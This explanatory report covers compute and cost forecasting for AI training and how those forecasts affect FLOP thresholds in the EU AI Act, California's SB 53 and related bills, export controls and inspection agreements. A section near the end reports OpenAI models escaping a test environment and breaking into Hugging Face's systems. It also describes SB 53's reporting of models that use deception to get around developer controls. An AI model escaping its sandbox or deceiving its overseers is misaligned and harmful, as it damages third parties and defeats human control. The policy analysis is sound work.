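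When the training method has changed, giving recent models more weight isn't enough, because even last year's models may mix two processes. It is better to forecast pretraining and reinforcement learning separately, each with its own compute, utilisation and growth rate, and then add the costs. The reinforcement learning series will be short, so its early growth rate should get little weight in forecasts beyond the point where that growth would exhaust the available chips.

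Old data remain useful after a trend breaks because they show how often breaks happen. Epoch AI found one clear break in the growth trend of frontier compute between 2010 and 2024. If breaks occur at random about once every 14 years, the chance of another within five years is about 30%. One break is too few to estimate the rate precisely, but a five-year forecast that rules out another is overconfident.

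## Using cost forecasts in compute rules

Several governments use training compute to decide which AI models to regulate. A legislature that writes a FLOP threshold into law is making a forecast, because the threshold will apply to models that nobody has trained yet. If the forecast is wrong, the law can burden too many developers, miss dangerous models, or both.

### Why laws count operations

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler give the main reasons for basing rules on training compute. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. A developer can work out how much compute it will use before training starts, and a cloud company that supplies the chips can check the amount without seeing the model's design. A developer that evades the rule by using less compute usually ends up with a weaker model. Compute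 also costs money, so a high enough threshold exempts small companies.

Small companies stay exempt from compute rules only while the training runs those rules cover are too expensive for them. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $139 million at $2 per chip-hour. Few organisations can pay that, but more can each time the price falls.

Capability tests would measure danger more directly than compute does, but they are hard to carry out. They also need a model to test, so a regulator can't use them to decide which developers to watch before training. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend compute as a first filter. A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold should have to notify the regulator and assess the model, and the results should determine which safeguards it needs.

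### The lines in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and its hardware.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025, sets a threshold ten times higher. According to the National Law Review, the law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. Frontier developers must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model. Most other duties apply only if the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

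New York and Illinois have since passed laws similar to California's, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three. All three rely on transparency, published safety frameworks and incident reports. New York's legislature first combined a 10^26 compute threshold with cost thresholds of about $100 million for large models and $5 million for smaller ones, then amended the act to match California's definitions. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that has no compute threshold and would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model.

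In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The bill would also have required a state agency to update this definition every year from 2027.

Lawmakers also have to decide which operations count. The EU and California both count training after pretraining. In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised against this, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to a model's compute. Reinforcement learning has weakened that argument. A model that uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and the same amount for reinforcement learning is above California's threshold, but would be below it if only pretraining counted.

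### How a dollar line drifts away from a FLOP line

As chips improve, a fixed sum buys more compute. If the price of computing falls 1.49x a year, the $139 million run and a $100 million test change as follows:

| Years from now | Cost of a 10^26 FLOP run | FLOP that $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $139 million | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| 1 | $93 million | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| 2 | $63 million | 1.6 × 10^26 |
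| 5 | $19 million | 5.3 × 10^26 |

SB 1047 covered a model only if it exceeded both limits, 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training cost. At these prices, the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run would drop below $100 million after about ten months. From then on, coverage would depend only on the dollar limit, and the compute that $100 million buys would grow by about half every year. If the law had covered models that exceeded either limit, the dollar limit would matter only for those first ten months, and the threshold would then stay at 10^26 FLOP.

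A shortage of chips has the opposite effect. At the $2.74 an hour that H100s rented for in mid-October 2026, $100 million buys only 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a dollar threshold covers smaller models than it did at $2. Low utilisation also reduces the compute that corresponds to the threshold. At the 10% utilisation assumed earlier for reinforcement learning, $100 million buys 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This could be an advantage, because a dollar threshold still works when developers move money into stages of training that add few FLOP.

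A dollar threshold also needs a rule for calculating cost. For example, the training cost of Google's Gemini Ultra exceeds $100 million at cloud rental prices, but not when the hardware cost is amortised. SB 1047 specified cloud prices, which are at least public.

Falling costs affect SB 53 too, although it has no cost test. If a 10^26 FLOP run costs $63 million in two years, a company with revenue well below $500 million could afford one. That company would have far fewer duties than a larger competitor whose model used the same compute.

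### More models above a fixed line

As developers train larger models, a fixed line captures more of them. Kumar and Manning forecast how many:

| Line | Models above it in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

Kumar and Manning start from the total compute used for AI. An existing forecast put its growth at 3.4x a year, while the compute used to train models in Epoch AI's database grew 6.3x a year from 2017 to 2023. They gave the slower rate three times as much weight, for an average of about 4.1x a year. They assumed that 40% of the total would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

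They then divided that training compute among models of different sizes, using a pattern that had been fairly stable since 2017:

share of compute used by models of size m or smaller ≈ (m / M)^k

M is the compute used by the year's largest model, and k is between 0.9 and 1.1. If k is 1, models that use at least a tenth as much compute as the largest account for 90% of the total.

The last input is s, the largest model's share of all training compute in a given year. GPT-3 accounted for 46% in 2020, and Google's Minerva accounted for 15% in 2022. Kumar and Manning expected more companies to train at the largest scale, which would lower the share.

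A simplified version of their simulation, with k fixed at 1, shows where the forecasts come from. Models with sizes between m and m + dm use a fraction dm / M of the total compute T. Dividing their compute by m gives their number, T × dm / (M × m). Adding these up from a line L to the largest model gives (T / M) × ln(M / L), and T / M is 1 / s, so

models above the line each year ≈ ln(M / L) / s

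Suppose s is 15%, and the largest model starts at Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 and grows 4.1x a year:

| Year | New models above 10^25 | New models above 10^26 | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 26 | 11 | 15 |
| 2026 | 35 | 20 | 15 |
| 2027 | 45 | 30 | 15 |
| 2028 | 54 | 39 | 15 |

The totals for the two fixed thresholds, about 160 and 100, are fairly close to the published medians. Each year, about nine more models cross either threshold than the year before, because ln(4.1) / 0.15 is 9.4. A regulator that plans for a constant number of new models each year will therefore have too few staff.

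Kumar and Manning also studied a line set relative to the largest training run so far. If the line is always a tenth of the largest run, M / L stays at 10 however fast the largest run grows. Their full simulation gives a median of 14 to 16 models above the line each year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35.

#### How far to trust the counts

Kumar and Manning point out that these forecasts are not counts of regulated models. The EU doesn't regulate models offered only in other countries, and its rules for general-purpose AI may not apply to image and video generators. But companies that modify a covered model may have duties of their own. Epoch AI's database includes only notable models, so the forecasts probably miss some smaller ones.

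The 10^26 forecast also depends on the largest run continuing to grow, and no known run has exceeded Grok 4. If the largest run stayed at 5 × 10^26 FLOP through 2028, the formula would give 11 new models a year above 10^26, or 43 in four years, which is just below the published interval.

If every compute estimate were four times too high, as Nesov's estimate for the Claude Opus 4 models may have been, the formula would overstate the count at either fixed line by ln(4) / 0.15, or about nine models a year. The count for a relative line wouldn't change, because an error shared by all models cancels out.

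A relative threshold is harder to apply, however. A developer would have to know the size of its competitors' largest runs, which they often keep secret, and a competitor could set a new record while the developer was still training. California's Department of Technology has to consider these problems when it reviews SB 53's definitions. Its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists three of the criteria: whether developers can tell before training if the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A relative threshold does poorly on all three. It would also release older models from regulation as the frontier advanced, although they would be no less dangerous.

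### Capable models below the line

Better algorithms create the opposite problem. If the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls 6x a year, which is Ho and colleagues' central estimate, matching a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take only 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP in two years, below both the EU's and California's thresholds.

SB 53 already left out some capable models soon after it passed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that only a few models exceeded the law's compute threshold, that DeepSeek's did not, and that more efficient training could leave riskier models below it. The legislature had anticipated this and acknowledged in the law's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may later pose catastrophic risks.

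By December 2026, some of Anthropic's leading Claude models had used less than 10^26 FLOP. The company warned that a 10^26 threshold could miss such models, and proposed 10^25 instead. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer under SB 53 if it had trained even one model above 10^26 FLOP, as Nesov thinks it has. But duties that apply to each frontier model, such as the transparency report, wouldn't cover its models below that threshold.

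California may lower its compute threshold to 10^25 under AB 1, which Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December 2026. The bill would also place independent evaluators inside companies and strengthen enforcement (Mowshowitz, 2026, *RTFB*). Mowshowitz strongly supports the bill, provided the legislature fixes some technical problems.

If algorithmic progress continues at 6x a year, lowering the threshold tenfold would offset about 1.3 years of it. It would also roughly double the number of models covered by the end of 2028, according to Kumar and Manning's medians. A 10^25 FLOP run costs about $14 million at the $2 rental price and would cost $6 million two years later, so the law would cover some fairly small companies. If the final bill keeps the $500 million revenue test, those companies would still be exempt from most of the law's duties.

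### Why SB 53 didn't cover the Hugging Face hack

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had opposed California's SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it a month after the incident. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports his claim that a lack of safeguards led to the break-in.

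The state said that the incident did not meet SB 53's "reporting threshold", as Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports. This probably refers to the harm an incident has to cause, not to the 10^26 compute line. SB 53 requires developers to report:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or loss of control of a model, that causes death or injury
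- harm from a catastrophic risk, which a committee analysis by the California State Assembly describes as one that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it

A break-in that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage fails the first two tests. The third test is harder to judge from outside, but the models were being evaluated at the time, which may have helped exclude them.

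The state's phrase doesn't show which of these tests the state applied. Outsiders also can't rule out the compute line, because the duty to report covers only models above 10^26 FLOP and they don't know how much compute these models used. If the harm test was decisive, lowering the line to 10^25 would not make a similar break-in reportable. The incident is therefore better evidence for changing the definition of a reportable incident than for changing the compute line.

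State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Pho that Newsom should have signed the earlier bill. In November 2026 Newsom published recommendations for a stricter law. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists broader incident reporting, state safety standards, independent testing during training and before release, and a power to order an emergency shutdown. Under rules like these, a developer whose model escapes during testing would be more likely to have legal duties, regardless of the compute threshold.

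### Caps, export controls and verified agreements

Some rules and proposals go further than SB 53 and try to limit AI development itself. Forecast errors matter more here because a project below the threshold may escape the limit entirely.

An international agreement that limits training would have to find the computer clusters capable of it. With 100 days and 40% utilisation, a 10^26 FLOP run needs about 29,000 H100 chips. Algorithmic progress reduces the number needed to match the resulting model:

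| Years from now | H100s needed at 2.8x a year | H100s needed at 6x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 4,800 |
| 2 | 3,700 | 800 |

The cost of a hidden project would fall even faster, because each unit of computing also gets cheaper.

Suppose inspectors check every cluster with more than 10,000 H100s. A hidden project could match today's 10^26 FLOP model on an uninspected cluster about a year from now if algorithms improve 2.8x a year, or seven months from now if they improve 6x a year. A project willing to train for 300 days could match it with about 9,600 chips using today's algorithms. Inspection rules therefore need to account for how long a cluster can run as well as its size.

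Hidden projects may improve more slowly than the table assumes, because many of the largest algorithmic gains appear only at large scale and a secret team might not learn the newest methods. One proposed agreement, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public, on the theory that inspectors would watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. In a LessWrong discussion, backslashN argued that Anthropic's disclosure undermines this theory, because unmonitored compute may soon be enough to train dangerous models. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concluded that a pause under Plan A couldn't last as long as its authors expected.

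Nesov replied that the danger depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities require. If Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the new methods of 2026 cut that to a third, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP, and a Fable 5.2 would take more. This is a good answer for today's most capable models, since inspectors have a fair chance of finding 29,000 chips. But if the compute required falls 6x a year, the number of chips needed halves about every five months. An agreement meant to last several years would need either much lower inspection limits or restrictions on the spread of algorithms.

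#### Export controls

Export controls reduce the number of advanced chips a country can buy, or make them more expensive there. Suppose controls triple the cost of computing. If algorithms improve 6x a year and hardware improves 1.49x, the cost of matching a given model falls 8.9x a year. The country could then match the model for its original price after log(3) / log(8.9) years, a delay of about six months. If the controls stay in place, they can also keep the country behind the frontier, because each new model arrives there late.

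An export rule that sets a fixed compute threshold for models has the same weakness as other fixed thresholds. In its last days, the Biden administration issued a framework with special controls on models above 10^26 FLOP. The Trump administration withdrew the framework in 2025. If it had stayed in force, its threshold would have excluded most of the Claude models released in 2026.

#### Caps on a company's research

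A government could instead limit the share of its compute that a company uses to make AI more capable. SB 27, a second California bill from December 2026, would set such limits on AI research and development. It would also require minimum spending on safety and security, and a delay before companies could use new models for AI research.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe how an outsider might verify a limit of this kind. Each company would record the chip-hours of every workload, with details such as its purpose, user, model and data. It would then classify each workload as capabilities research or something else and publish the totals. In their example, capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%. They warn that this basic version couldn't reliably verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to disguise their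 research. They think stricter audits could limit the error to about 6%.

A cap on research's share of a company's compute doesn't limit the total amount used for research. If the company's compute spending grows 4x a year and each dollar buys 1.49x as much compute as the year before, its total compute grows about 6x a year. Cutting the research share from 66% to 20% reduces research compute by a factor of 3.3, which growth would reverse in eight months, or longer if chip prices stay high. SB 27 lets the government change its limits, so a spending forecast could help the government decide when to change them. According to Mowshowitz, the commentator Roon supports other parts of the bill but worries about using fractions of compute as a measure.

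### Revising the line

Lawmakers could update a fixed line regularly, but they would first have to decide what the line is for. Starting from 10^26 FLOP, with algorithms improving 6x a year and the largest models growing 4.1x, the line would have to move in opposite directions for different purposes:

| Years from now | To keep covering the same capability | To keep covering the same number of new models each year |
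|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.1 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^27 |

After two years the two thresholds differ by a factor of about 600, so a threshold left at 10^26 can be too low for a regulator with limited staff and too high to catch a particular danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* gives reasons to move it in either direction. Greater algorithmic efficiency is a reason to lower it. Reasons to raise it include evidence that models near the threshold are fairly harmless and the growing number of small developers that could cross it. The right level also depends on how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can cope with attacks.

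If a compute threshold is meant to cover models with a particular capability, the forecast can also guide how often to revise it. If the compute needed for that capability falls 6x a year, a threshold set correctly in January is six times too high by December. An agency could set the threshold for the middle of the year, making it too low by a factor of 2.4 in January and too high by the same factor in December. That error is no worse than the typical error in a good estimate of training compute. If the legislature takes another year to approve each change, the threshold will be too high by a further factor of six.

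The California Department of Technology's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, with new ones every year after that, according to State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The weakness of this schedule is that the legislature has to pass a law before any recommendation takes effect. The EU can move more quickly because the Commission can amend its own threshold.

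#### Testing capability instead

A limit based on capability wouldn't drift as algorithms improved. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. They would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A more efficient algorithm lowers the loss, so a company couldn't stay within the limit just by using less compute. Kaplan welcomed the idea but noted drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. Pretraining loss also leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning.

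Direct tests of dangerous skills reflect those gains, but they take time and a regulator can't run them on every model. It can still use compute to choose which models to test. By the simplified formula, a threshold of 10^25 would have sent 35 models for testing in 2026, and a threshold of 10^26 would have sent 20. The regulator can therefore also use the forecast to estimate how many evaluators it needs. A safer filter would add other triggers, such as a large number of users, to catch models trained with less compute.

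#### Regulating the developer

Another solution is to attach most duties to companies instead of models. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists the choice of companies among the decisions California still has to make to implement SB 53. A test based on revenue or total research spending is much less sensitive to errors in compute estimates. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, so it would exceed Michigan's proposed $100 million limit even if outsiders had misjudged the compute of every Claude model by a factor of four. A company would also stay covered if it found a way to train its next model with less compute.

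A threshold based on company size can miss a new company that trains a dangerous model cheaply. At 6x algorithmic progress, matching today's $139 million model two years from now would cost $1.7 million, far below any spending threshold under discussion. A revenue threshold would also miss the company until it had customers. A law could therefore use company size to decide who must take on expensive duties, such as outside audits and a full safety framework, and require a basic capability test of any developer above a much lower compute threshold. Regulators would still have to revise the compute threshold, but if they set it too low, a small developer would have to run one test instead of a full compliance programme.
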